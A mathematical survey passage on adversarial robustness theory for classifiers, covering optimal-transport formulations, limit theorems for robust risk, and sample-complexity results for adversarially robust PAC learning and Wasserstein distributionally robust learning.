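### Why a finite convex cost is stable

Kim and Kwon replace the hard budget with costs of the form c(x, x') = h(x − x'). The function h is symmetric, continuous and strictly convex, with h(0) = 0, and it grows faster than any linear function. It also satisfies a technical condition on its shape far from 0. The standard example is (d/ε)^p, where d is the Euclidean distance and p > 1.

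The three-point example shows the effect when the cost is d²/4, with d still the ℓ1 distance. Moving every class to the origin forces an error of ⅔ at a transport cost of ¼, so the penalised value is 0.417. Shifting class 3 outwards by 0.1 lowers this value to 0.399, while a shift of 0.01 lowers it only to 0.415.

This cost technically violates the assumptions, because no power of the ℓ1 distance is strictly convex. For example, the moves (1, 0), (0, 1) and their midpoint (½, ½) all have ℓ1 length 1. Many image attacks measure distance by the largest change in any pixel, which fails for the same reason. The stability proof doesn't need strict convexity, but the uniqueness results below do.

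Stability comes from the shape of the potentials. The second c-transform described earlier gives optimal potentials of the form

g_i(x) = inf over z of { f_i(z) + h(x − z) }, with f_i between 0 and 1.

Staying at x has zero cost, so g_i(x) is at most 1, and moves with cost above 1 don't affect it. The remaining moves lie in a bounded region, where the cost, being finite and convex, has a maximum slope L_c. Shifting x by a distance s therefore changes g_i by at most L_c·s. This Lipschitz constant depends only on the cost, so the same constant holds for the potentials of every data distribution. The hard-budget cost has no such constant because it jumps from 0 to infinity.

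Suppose a sequence of data distributions converges to μ. The corresponding potentials are bounded and share a Lipschitz constant, so some subsequence of them converges uniformly on every bounded region. The limit satisfies the learner's constraints and is optimal for μ, so the optimal values converge to R\*(μ). Along subsequences, the robust classifiers converge at every point to a robust classifier for μ, and the optimal attacks converge to an optimal attack for μ. If the limiting solution is unique, the whole sequence converges to it.

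### Fluctuations around the expected value

How much does R\*(μ^n) vary from one sample to the next? For these costs, and if the optimal potentials for μ are unique, Kim and Kwon prove that

√n [ R\*(μ^n) − E R\*(μ^n) ] → N(0, σ²) in distribution, with σ² = Σ_i ∫ g_i² dμ_i − (Σ_i ∫ g_i dμ_i)².

This σ² is the variance of the learner's guarantee at one random labelled input. To leading order, the sample value fluctuates like the average of the population's potentials over the sample.

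The proof adapts a method that *Central Limit Theorems for General Transportation Costs* (del Barrio, González-Sanz and Loubes, 2021) uses for ordinary transport. It uses the Efron–Stein inequality, which bounds the variance of a function of independent samples by the effect of redrawing one of them. Here the function is the error from keeping the potentials fixed. Redrawing one input changes this error by at most 1/n times the difference between the sample's and the population's potentials at two inputs, and that difference vanishes by stability.

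In the earlier example with class 1 (mass 0.6) at 0, class 2 (mass 0.4) at 1 and squared distance as the cost, the potentials are g_1 = 1 and g_2 = ½. The formula gives

σ² = 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · ¼ − 0.8² = 0.06.

We can check this directly. If class 2 has a share q below ½ in the sample, the value is q/2, which has variance ¼ · 0.24/n = 0.06/n. With 1,000 inputs, the value is 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.008.

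### The cross terms

Multiplying out the square in σ² produces a term −2 ∫ g_i dμ_i ∫ g_j dμ_j for every pair of classes. In the example this term equals −0.24, and without it the variance would be 0.30, five times the correct value. These terms arise because all the classes share one sample. Each input that falls into class 1 leaves one fewer for the other classes, so the class frequencies are negatively correlated.

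Results on ordinary transport usually assume a separate, independent sample from each distribution. Under that assumption, adding a constant to one potential and subtracting it from the other leaves the variance unchanged. In the classification game, this shift changes the variance because the constants multiply class frequencies that vary from sample to sample. The potentials must therefore be fully unique, not just unique up to a constant.

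If the two classes in the same example have equal frequencies, the optimal potentials are no longer unique, since every pair with g_1 + g_2 = 1.5 and neither potential above 1 is optimal. The variance formula gives (g_1 − g_2)²/4, which is 1/16 for the pair (1, ½) and 0 for (¾, ¾), and neither value is correct. The sample value is half the share of whichever class is rarer in the sample, so √n [R\*(μ^n) − ¼] converges to −¼|Z|, where Z is a standard normal variable. This limit is never positive, so it can't be normal. *A Unifying Approach to Distributional Limits for Empirical Optimal Transport* (2022) finds the same pattern in ordinary transport, where the limit is the supremum of a Gaussian process over all optimal potentials.

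### When the solutions are unique

Kim and Kwon prove that, under the same costs, the optimal attack is unique for any number of classes if each class measure has a density and a connected support. A measure with a density has only one cheapest plan to a given target, and this plan sends each input to a single destination. If two different attacks were both optimal, a blend of them would send some inputs to two destinations. There would then be a cheaper way to reach the blended distribution, which would make it better than either attack and contradict their optimality.

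For the potentials they need two classes, and the result depends on whether the optimal attack leaves any mass unmatched:

- In the non-degenerate case, it does. An unmatched input has a guarantee of exactly 1. The transport plan fixes the slope of each potential, and because the supports are connected, the slopes and this one value determine everything else. The potentials are unique, and so is the robust classifier.
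- In the degenerate case, the attack matches all the mass, which requires equal class frequencies. The slopes are still fixed but the level isn't, so (g_1 + a, g_2 − a) can also be optimal. The limit theorem then doesn't apply.

It matters that the supports are connected, because otherwise the level can shift separately in different regions. This can happen when each class consists of two distant clusters and the attack fully matches each cluster with a nearby cluster of the other class.

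With three or more classes, uniqueness of the potentials remains an assumption, partly because the mass moved by even a unique attack may be divided into groups in several ways. Suppose the attack brings masses 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 of classes 1, 2 and 3 to one location. These could form the group {1, 2, 3}, with 0.1 from each class, leaving 0.1 of class 1 alone. They could also form the pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3}, with 0.1 from each class in each pair. Kim and Kwon leave open whether the optimal division is unique. For the hard budget, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* describes general conditions for uniqueness of the best robust classifier as an open question.

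### Centring at a population value

The limit theorem describes fluctuations around E R\*(μ^n), but a confidence interval for R\*(μ) also requires the gap between E R\*(μ^n) and R\*(μ) to be small. In the equal-frequency example, this gap is about 0.2/√n, as large as the fluctuations themselves. For ordinary transport with squared Euclidean cost, *Distributional Limit Theory for Optimal Transport* (del Barrio, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2025) gives upper bounds on the gap under smoothness conditions. The bounds are of order 1/n in dimension 1, log(n)/n in dimension 2 and n^(−2/d) in dimension d ≥ 3. These rates are sharp up to logarithmic factors, so from dimension 5 on the gap can exceed the fluctuations, which are of order n^(−1/2).

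Kim and Kwon get around this by adding random noise with a fixed distribution χ to every input, in the population as well as in the sample. Write μ^χ and μ^(n,χ) for the noisy versions. If the optimal potentials for μ^χ are unique, then

√n [ R\*(μ^(n,χ)) − R\*(μ^χ) ] → N(0, σ_χ²) in distribution.

The variance has the same form as before, with each g_i(x) replaced by its average over the noise around x. Averaging makes the potentials so smooth that a central limit theorem holds for all of them at once. The data must not have heavy tails, and the noise must have a density with more than d/2 integrable derivatives. Gaussian noise has such a density and also gives every class a density and a connected support, so with two classes we only need to exclude the degenerate case.

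The resulting interval is for R\*(μ^χ), not R\*(μ). By the Lipschitz property, the two differ by at most L_c times the average length of the noise. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s on each, this length is about 55s. If L_c = 4, this bound guarantees a difference below 0.01 only when s is below about 0.00005. With so little noise, the smoothed potentials may still be rough, and the normal approximation may need a very large sample. Smoothing also means that a linear programme can only approximate the sample's value, because the smoothed sample no longer consists of finitely many points.

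### How well the sample's classifier does on new data

Suppose that a learner finds a classifier f^n that is optimal for the sample. Its excess risk Δ is its worst-case payoff on μ minus R\*(μ). Kim and Kwon prove that

0 ≤ Δ ≤ 2 · max(2, L_c) · W_1(μ, μ^n),

where W_1 charges the distance between inputs, plus 1 if their labels differ.

This again follows from the c-transform. The worst-case payoff of any classifier f is 1 − Σ_i ∫ g_i dμ_i, where g_i is the c-transform of f_i. Each g_i has Lipschitz constant L_c, however irregular f is. Replacing μ by μ^n therefore changes the payoff by at most max(2, L_c) · W_1(μ, μ^n). The proof of the theorem applies this bound to f^n and to the population's best classifier.

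An adversary can help an unrestricted learner generalise by making memorisation a poor strategy. Without an adversary, a classifier that labels every training input correctly and every other input wrongly has a training error of 0. If the transport cost is finite and small for short moves, the adversary can shift each training input slightly and cause an error at almost no transport cost. The memorising classifier then has a payoff near 1 on the sample, so the learner won't choose it.

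If the data have a finite third moment, the expected excess risk is of the following order:

| Input dimension | Rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) |
| 2 | n^(−1/2), times a logarithmic factor |
| d ≥ 3 | n^(−1/d) |

The rates for W_1 come from *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (2013). In dimension 2, Kim and Kwon give the square root of log(1 + n), but the theorem, as Fournier (2022) restates it in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, has log(1 + n). They also omit the factor 2 in the inequality above from their explicit bound for finite third moments.

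### The Lipschitz constant and the hard budget

For the cost (d/ε)^p, only moves of length at most ε cost 1 or less. The slope of the cost at distance t is p·t^(p−1)/ε^p, which is largest at t = ε, so

L_c = p/ε.

No smaller constant works for every classifier. Kim and Kwon's proof shows that L_c is finite, but it uses a larger region than necessary and so gives a much larger constant. For p = 10 and ε = 0.5, that constant is about 490,000 instead of 20.

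All of this concerns the penalised value, which isn't an error rate. One can still get from one to the other. The penalised adversary could use any attack with a hard budget r < ε, at a transport cost of at most (r/ε)^p, and it never gains by moving an input further than ε. So for every classifier,

adversarial risk at budget r − (r/ε)^p ≤ penalised worst-case payoff ≤ adversarial risk at budget ε.

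A large p makes the subtracted term small but the potentials steep:

| p | L_c at ε = 1 | L_c at ε = 0.1 | (r/ε)^p at r = 0.8ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 20 | 200 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 50 | 500 | 0.00001 |

With p = 20, a guarantee on the penalised payoff is nearly a guarantee against a hard budget of 0.8ε. But once L_c exceeds 2, doubling L_c doubles the bound on Δ, and in dimension d ≥ 3, offsetting that increase takes 2^d times as many samples. As p tends to infinity, the cost approaches the hard budget and the bound becomes useless.

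### Image-sized inputs

The rate n^(−1/d) is 0.986 for MNIST, which has n = 60,000 training images of d = 784 pixels each, and 0.996 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each. Halving the rate for MNIST would take 2^784 times as many images, or about 10²³⁶.

For inputs with 500 values between 0 and 1, and distance measured as the largest change in any value, Fournier bounds the expected W_1 between the sample and population distributions of the inputs by 2.00/n^(1/500). W_1 can't exceed 1 here, so the constant 2.00 makes the bound uninformative until n exceeds 2^500, about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

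The W_1 bound may be pessimistic. According to *Sharp Convergence Rates for Empirical Optimal Transport with Smooth Costs* (2021), the rate n^(−1/d) is inherent to transport problems in general, but smooth costs allow faster convergence. Even if the exponent doubled, as it does for squared distance in ordinary transport, halving the bound for MNIST would take about 10¹¹⁸ times as many images.

The problem affects the confidence interval as well as the proof. In the earlier example of two identical Gaussian classes in 3,072 dimensions, almost certainly no two sampled points are within 70 of each other. Under the cost (d/ε)², matching two points is worthwhile only if they are within 1.41ε of each other, so the sample value is 0 for every ε up to 49, while the population value is ½. All the guarantees on the sample equal 1, so the estimated σ is 0. A normal confidence interval around the sample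 value would have zero width and miss the population value by ½.

For data with bounded support, Kim and Kwon replace d in the rate by any k > 2 that exceeds the data's upper Wasserstein dimension, a fractal dimension. For images, which do not fill pixel space as Gaussian noise does, this dimension can be far below the number of pixels. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) gives some reason to expect that this matters in practice. In its experiments on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other image collections, the number of training images needed generally increased with the estimated intrinsic dimension, although other features of the data also mattered.

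At k = 20, halving the rate takes about a million times as many samples, which is far less than the factor of 10²³⁶ but still out of reach. For data in a 20-dimensional ball of diameter 1, Fournier's bound on W_1 is 6.00/n^(1/20). The excess-risk theorem multiplies this bound by at least 4, so the result falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 4 × 10²⁷.

Better rates need stronger assumptions about the classes. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies how the best possible rates depend on the geometry of the decision boundary. It finds that, for a range of attack radii, a classifier that attains the best ordinary rate over a whole family of distributions can't also attain the best adversarial rate. In one case, limiting the ordinary excess risk to order n^(−1/2) raises the adversarial excess risk by a factor of order n^(1/24). Both excess risks still converge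 to 0, and ignoring constants, the factor is only about 1.8 at a million samples.

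## Restricted model classes and agnostic PAC learning

The n^(−1/d) rates apply to a learner who may use any classifier. In practice, a learner fits a linear rule or a network of fixed architecture. The resulting class H is much smaller, so learning can require fewer samples, but H may exclude every classifier that comes near the transport optimum.

### Three parts of the risk

Write Risk(f) for the adversarial risk of f under a hard budget, R\* for its unrestricted minimum and R_H for its infimum over H. The risk of a classifier f̂ learned from a sample then splits as

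Risk(f̂) = R\* + (R_H − R\*) + (Risk(f̂) − R_H).

Optimal transport determines R\*, which equals 1 − B\*. The approximation gap R_H − R\* depends on H and on the data distribution but not on the sample. The estimation error Risk(f̂) − R_H includes both the error from an unrepresentative sample and the error from an optimiser's failure to find the best fit. Transport theory does not determine how the excess over R\* divides between the approximation gap and the estimation error.

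The approximation gap is never negative. With three or more classes, it can be positive even if H contains every hard classifier; for example, it is ⅙ in the equal-mass triangle where only pairs of classes can meet. The estimation error can be negative if the learner's output lies outside H.

### Two classifiers with different flaws

The barycenter formula depends on two steps. The first swaps the order in which the adversary and the learner move. The second has the learner predict, at each location, the class with the most mass after the attack. Either step can fail when the model class H is restricted.

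Suppose classes 1 and 2 are equally frequent and lie at 0 and 5, respectively, and ε = 1. H contains only two hard classifiers. Both label everything below 3 as class 1 and everything else as class 2, except that one mislabels the point −1 as class 2 and the other mislabels the point 1 as class 2.

| The learner may use | Learner moves first | Adversary moves first |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two classifiers | ½ | ¼ |
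| Any blend of the two | ¼ | ¼ |
| Any classifier | 0 | 0 |

If the learner moves first, the adversary sends all of class 1 to the point that the chosen classifier misclassifies. If the adversary moves first, it does best by sending half of class 1 to −1 and half to 1, so that either classifier misclassifies half of class 1.

Blending the classifiers makes H convex and gives the game the same value whichever player moves first. The payoff is linear in the classifier and concave in the attack, so a minimax theorem applies to convex H under suitable compactness conditions. But the barycenter formula still gives 0, while the best blend has a risk of ¼. The mass of λ measures how much a learner could classify correctly if it could choose any label at every location, and blending these two classifiers doesn't allow that.

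For a restricted class H, one would have to replace λ(X) by the largest mass that any single classifier in H classifies correctly. The learner's choices at different locations then depend on one another, so the problem no longer splits into groups of inputs that can meet. 1 − B\* is therefore still a lower bound on the value of the restricted game, but may not equal it.

Networks of a fixed size usually form a nonconvex class, because averaging the outputs of two networks generally takes a larger network. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) argues that both players need to randomise, and gives algorithms for learning a mixture of classifiers that approximately reaches the value of the randomised game. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) calls a saddle point between a deterministic classifier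 and a deterministic attack a pure Nash equilibrium. The example has no such equilibrium, because an attack on one classifier's flaw always makes the other classifier the better reply.

### What a robust PAC learner must achieve

A PAC learner competes with R_H instead of R\*. Let U(x) be the set of inputs into which the adversary can turn x, such as the ball of radius ε around x. The learner knows U, which may be any rule that gives each x a non-empty set. For two classes and a hard classifier h,

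Risk(h) = P( h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ),

where (x, y) is a random labelled input. Since ε already stands for the budget, write γ for the permitted excess risk and δ for the permitted probability of failure.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, define H as robustly PAC learnable in the agnostic setting if, for every γ and δ between 0 and 1, there are a sample size n and a learning rule A such that, for every data distribution μ,

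P( Risk(A(S)) ≤ inf over h in H of Risk(h) + γ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here S consists of n independent draws from μ, and the same n has to work for every μ. In the realisable setting, the same n has to work only for distributions on which some member of H has zero robust risk. A proper learner always returns a member of H, while an improper learner may return any classifier.

Without an adversary, H is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and minimising the training error over H is then enough to learn it. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way, which is 3 for linear classifiers in the plane. The obvious robust counterpart to minimising training error is robust empirical risk minimisation, which picks the member of H with the lowest adversarial error on the sample.

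### A simple class that defeats every proper learner

Robust empirical risk minimisation can fail even when the VC dimension is 1. Montasser and colleagues show this with a construction that uses hidden flaws like those in the two-classifier example.

Suppose 3n inputs of class 1 have balls that don't overlap. Each classifier in H labels every point class 1 except at n isolated points, one in each of n different balls. H contains one classifier for each choice of n balls, and no two classifiers share an exception. So if two points are both exceptions for one classifier, neither is an exception for any other. H therefore can't label any two points in all four ways, and its VC dimension is at most 1.

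Now let the data be uniform on 2n of the 3n inputs, where the learner is not told which 2n. One member of H has all its flaws in the unused balls, so its robust risk is 0. But a sample of n inputs leaves at least half of the mass unseen, and a proper learner must return a classifier with n flaws. It can only guess which of the unseen balls are unused. For at least one choice of the 2n inputs, the robust risk of the returned classifier exceeds ⅛ with probability at least 1/7.

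Combining such classes for every n gives a single class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn, however large the sample. An improper learner can predict class 1 everywhere, which has zero risk on these distributions. A majority vote among three members of H with separate flaws does the same, although each member alone is vulnerable.

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that a proper learner suffices when both H and its margin class have finite VC dimension. For each classifier in H, the margin class contains the set of inputs that the adversary can move across the classifier's decision boundary. For linear classifiers and perturbations within a Euclidean ball, these sets are strips, and the class of strips has finite VC dimension. The paper suggests that most natural classes meet the condition. Montasser and colleagues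 leave open whether specific neural network classes need improper learning.

### The compression argument

For an improper learner, finite VC dimension is enough under every perturbation rule U. The proof builds a majority vote that depends on only a few training examples. In the realisable setting it goes as follows:

1. Fix a subset size s, proportional to the VC dimension. For every subset of s training examples, find a member of H that is correct on all permitted perturbations of those examples. This gives a finite list of candidates.
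2. Add every permitted perturbation of every training example to the data. There may be infinitely many, but the candidates can distinguish only finitely many kinds, so keep one point of each kind.
3. For any weighting of these points, some candidate errs on less than a third of the weight. A boosting algorithm repeatedly raises the weight of points that the chosen candidates get wrong. It ends with a list of candidates of which at least 5/9 are correct at every point.
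4. Draw a small random selection from this list. For a suitable selection, each point's share of correct votes changes by less than 1/18, so the majority remains correct everywhere.

The final vote makes no robust errors on the sample, and k training examples determine it completely. If those k examples were fixed in advance, the other n − k would be a fresh test set. A classifier with risk above γ would pass that test with probability below (1 − γ)^(n−k). There are at most n^k ways to choose the examples in order, so with probability at least 1 − δ

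Risk ≤ (k·ln n + ln(1/δ))/(n − k).

For k = 20, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 1.9%. Neither the number of pixels nor the size of U(x) appears in the formula.

The number k grows like vc·vc\*, where vc is the VC dimension and vc\* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. The required sample size is therefore of order

(vc·vc\*/γ)·log(vc·vc\*/γ) + log(1/δ)/γ.

For linear classifiers, vc\* is proportional to vc. In general, only vc\* < 2^(vc+1) holds, so the bound can be exponential in the VC dimension.

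### From the realisable to the agnostic case

In the agnostic setting, every member of H may make robust errors on the sample. The learner first finds the largest subset S' of the sample on which some member of H makes no robust errors. It then applies the realisable learner to small selections from S' and boosts the resulting classifiers until their majority vote is robustly correct on all of S'. This vote makes no more robust errors on the full sample than the best member of H.

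Because the vote again depends on few examples, its risk on new data is close to its risk on the sample. The errors outside S' make the comparison less precise, so the sample size grows like 1/γ² instead of 1/γ. The reduction, which adapts an argument by David, Moran and Yehudayoff, also adds logarithmic factors.

Montasser and colleagues don't offer this as a practical method. It needs about n^vc calls to a solver for robust empirical risk minimisation, and each call may be hard to compute. The theorems extend to more than two classes if we replace the VC dimension with the graph dimension, a multiclass counterpart.

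A class with infinite VC dimension can still be robustly learnable. For example, if H contains all classifiers, its VC dimension is infinite. But if the adversary can turn any input into any other, only the two constant classifiers can be robust, and in the realisable case one labelled example is enough to identify the correct one.

### Sharper bounds, 2022 to 2026

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, found a dimension that characterises which classes are robustly learnable and how many samples are needed to learn them. This dimension depends on H and U together. They also constructed a minimax optimal learner and showed that their 2019 learner can be far from optimal.

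In August 2026, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* lowered the exponential bound for VC classes to order vc/γ in the realisable case. Bagging trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by voting. The 2019 paper had suggested trying it as a kind of improper learner. The new bound also removes the input dimension from an earlier bound for learning with tolerance, where the learner is compared only with classifiers that withstand attacks with a slightly larger budget.

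In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved upper bounds of order

(vc + log(1/δ))/γ in the realisable setting and (vc + log(1/δ))/γ² in the agnostic setting.

These bounds hold for every U and match the lower bounds for learning without an adversary. For a VC dimension of 10, the leading factor falls from as much as 10 · 2¹¹ = 20,480 to 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the agnostic setting, halving γ requires four times as many samples in any input dimension.

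Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robust learning is statistically no harder than ordinary learning in this worst-case sense. It can be harder on particular distributions. Montasser and colleagues cite a result of Schmidt and colleagues for mixtures of two spherical Gaussians in d dimensions, where ordinary learning needs a constant number of samples and robust learning needs at least order √d/log d. The two results are compatible because a worst-case bound for ordinary learning already allows for distributions much harder than these Gaussians. The risk can also be large even when its excess over R_H is small, since the adversary may make R_H itself large.

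### Uniform bounds for Wasserstein adversaries

PAC theorems of this kind cover adversaries with a separate set of permitted moves for each input. For a budget on the average move, Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances*, study a learner who picks the member of H with the lowest worst-case loss over a W_p ball of radius ε around the sample. They assume that the data space has finite diameter D and that every loss function in the class lies between 0 and M and is L-Lipschitz. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess worst-case risk over the best member of H is at most

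48·J/√n + 48·L·D^p/(ε^(p−1)·√n) + 3M·√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

J measures the complexity of the class. Let N(u) be the smallest number of functions such that every loss function in the class is within u of one of them at every input. Then J is the integral of √(log N(u)) over all u > 0. If the loss depends smoothly on k bounded parameters, J grows roughly like √k.

How does this avoid the n^(−1/d) rate? The bound for an unrestricted learner used W_1(μ, μ^n), which is the largest difference between population and sample averages over all 1-Lipschitz functions. In high dimensions that family is so rich that the difference shrinks very slowly. With a fixed class, the duality formula for average budgets leaves only the c-transforms of that class's loss functions to compare. Taking a c-transform never moves two loss functions further apart:

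|sup over x' of {ℓ(x') − λc(x, x')} − sup over x' of {ℓ'(x') − λc(x, x')}| ≤ sup over x' of |ℓ(x') − ℓ'(x')|.

A finite cover of the original losses therefore also covers their c-transforms for each multiplier λ, and varying λ adds only one more parameter. If J is finite, the error shrinks like n^(−1/2).

The bound can still depend on the input dimension d through J. For regression with a single neuron, Lee and Raginsky get a constant of order √d. For a Gaussian kernel class, one factor in the constant is (32 + 2560·d·r²/σ²)^((d+1)/2), where r is the radius of the input space and σ is the kernel width. With d = 10 and r = σ, that factor is already about 2 × 10²⁴.

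For p = 2, the middle term grows like 1/ε, so the guarantee weakens as the adversary's budget ε shrinks. For p = 1, the bound doesn't depend on ε. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) objects that such a bound does not reduce to the ordinary one at ε = 0. It has the correct rate there, n^(−1/2), but also an extra term of order L·D/√n.

Lee and Raginsky also prove a bound that requires only one well-behaved loss function in the class. Its constant contains (D/ε)^p, so the bound tightens as the adversary's budget ε grows. If a classifier's loss jumps just outside the sample, an adversary with a small budget may not reach the jump, but one with a larger budget can, and the learner then rejects that classifier.

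### Hard budgets, soft budgets and reweighting

*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) removes the dependence on the size of the ball for a wide range of costs. These include the hard budget and soft versions of it, in which moves up to a given length have zero cost and the cost of longer moves grows with their length. Changing a label has infinite cost. The losses must be bounded and Lipschitz in the input, and any possible move must have a bounded cost.

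The excess risk again depends on a covering integral divided by √n. How much the multiplier λ adds to the covering number depends on the penalty for moving a point beyond the free distance. If the penalty grows like t^q, where t is the excess distance, λ adds as much as q extra parameters. If the penalty also has a linear term, λ adds as much as one. Under the hard budget, λ adds nothing.

The excess-risk bound has a good rate but large constants. Suppose losses range from 0 to 1 and the class has k parameters with N(u) = (3/u)^k. Under the hard budget, the bound's complexity term is then about 68·√(k/n). For k = 100, reducing this term to 0.1 takes about 46 million samples.

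The Lipschitz condition also excludes the 0-1 loss of a hard classifier. Any two different hard classifiers differ by 1 at some input, so a cover accurate to within less than 1 at every input would have to list every classifier in the class. The class with hidden flaws therefore doesn't contradict these theorems.

Birrell and Shen give the first such guarantees for an adversary that can reweight inputs, making some more frequent, as well as move them. An f-divergence, such as relative entropy, penalizes the reweighting, and a transport cost penalizes the moves. Unlike the adversary in the classification game, this one can change the class frequencies. The theorem requires a finite set of labels, and its failure probability includes a term for each class, which becomes large if the class is rare.

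### Certificates without Lipschitz losses

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) bounds the worst-case loss of a fixed classifier without the Lipschitz assumption. For each data point, let Δ(t) be the largest rise in loss that a move of length at most t can cause, and let M(t) be the largest Δ(t) over the data points. Under a W_1 limit of ε, the worst-case rise in expected loss is at most the height at ε of the lowest concave curve lying above M. Averaging a similar construction for each point separately gives a lower bound.

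In the earlier example of ten points at distances 0.1 to 1.0 from the boundary, a W_1 limit of 0.1 allows an error of 40%. The lower bound is 29.3%, and the upper bound is 100% because it is calculated as if every point were as close to the boundary as the nearest one. A Lipschitz bound would be infinite because the 0-1 loss jumps at the boundary.

Chu also derives a complexity measure from these curves, but its generalisation bound replaces the n^(−1/2) rate with a transport budget of order n^(−1/d). This brings back the dependence on dimension that Lee and Raginsky avoid, although Chu argues that the bound can still help with some overparameterised networks.

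A bound that uses the structure of a particular model class can be better than a general one. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, study linear regression with squared loss, which isn't Lipschitz on an unbounded space. For W_p balls with p ≥ 2, they prove in-sample error rates of n^(−1/2), or n^(−1) if the true coefficients are sparse and the data matrix meets an eigenvalue condition. These rates require the ball's radius to shrink as n grows, so they concern robust training as a way to recover the true coefficients and don't extend to an adversary with a fixed budget.

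### A floor and an excess

The following numbers are invented. In each case the learned classifier has an adversarial risk of 0.32.

| Case | Unrestricted optimum R\* | Approximation gap | Estimation error | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

The optimal transport lower bound on risk is the same in A and B, but the learner in A needs a richer class, while the learner in B needs more data or a better training procedure. A PAC guarantee of at most 0.02 excess risk would hold in both A and C. In C, no classifier can improve on the learned classifier's risk by more than 0.02, whereas in A some classifier has less than a third of the learned classifier's risk.

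We can use both kinds of information to estimate the approximation gap. If R\* is 0.10, the measured risk is 0.32 and a PAC theorem bounds the estimation error by 0.02, the gap must be at least 0.20. R\* has to be the population value, because the sample value is usually lower, and using it would attribute to H errors that no classifier could avoid.
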